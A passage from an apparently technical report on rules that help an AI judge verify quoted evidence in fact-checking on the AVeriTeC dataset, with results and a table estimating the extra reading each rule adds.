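Almost all the damage was on AVeriTeC, the dataset of real-world claims that Xu also used. Accuracy there fell from 71% to 65%, slightly below the 66% that a judge would get by answering "refuted" every time. The system ended with "not enough information" on 30 of the 100 claims, though annotators had given only six of them that label. Some of these abstentions came from the judge itself.

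Most of the loss came from the attribution rule, which runs when it finds certain words. It treated "states" as a verb of speaking in the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", a mistake that a better trigger would avoid. The conflict rule, the most relevant to selective evidence, removed no correct verdicts, but five cases are too few to call it safe.

The coverage rule, which depends on how a model fills in its reply, had no effect in this run. In a separate test with ten judges, the rule overturned 15 verdicts by one model that often reported low coverage for claims it had marked as supported.

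None of the four rules reveals text that the judge never received. A judge who sees only "The drug cut hospital admissions by 40%" can honestly mark the passage as support, report full coverage and declare no conflict. The conflict rule helps only if a window, an opponent or a search supplies the contrary passage and the judge recognises it as contrary.

### How much more the judge has to read

To estimate the extra reading, suppose an answer contains ten 30-word quotations from a source with 400 pages of 500 words each. Suppose also that the source's sentences average 25 words and the judge reads 250 words a minute.

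| Rule | Assumption | Extra words | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence on each side | 50 words per quotation | 500 | 2 minutes |
| One page on each side | 1,000 words per quotation | 10,000 | 40 minutes |
| No ellipses | One quotation has a 50-word gap, now filled | 50 | 12 seconds |
| Fuller quotations | 1.27 times as long | about 80 | 20 seconds |
| Rewritten version beside the original | 40 words per quotation | 400 | 1.6 minutes |
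| Adjoining text on demand | Two demands of 200 words | 400 | 1.6 minutes |
| Passages against the claim | Three passages of 30 words, each with a sentence on either side | 240 | 1 minute |
| The whole source | 400 pages | 200,000 | over 13 hours |

The conflict and coverage rules add nothing to read, because a program applies them to the judge's reply. Marking a gap adds two or three words.

A developer could combine a one-sentence window, adjoining text on demand and a search for contrary passages. Together these would add 1,140 words, which take less than five minutes to read. The window would fix many careless cuts, and asking for adjoining text could settle doubts about what surrounds a quotation. To find a qualification forty pages away, the judge would still depend on the search or on an opponent who had read that far.
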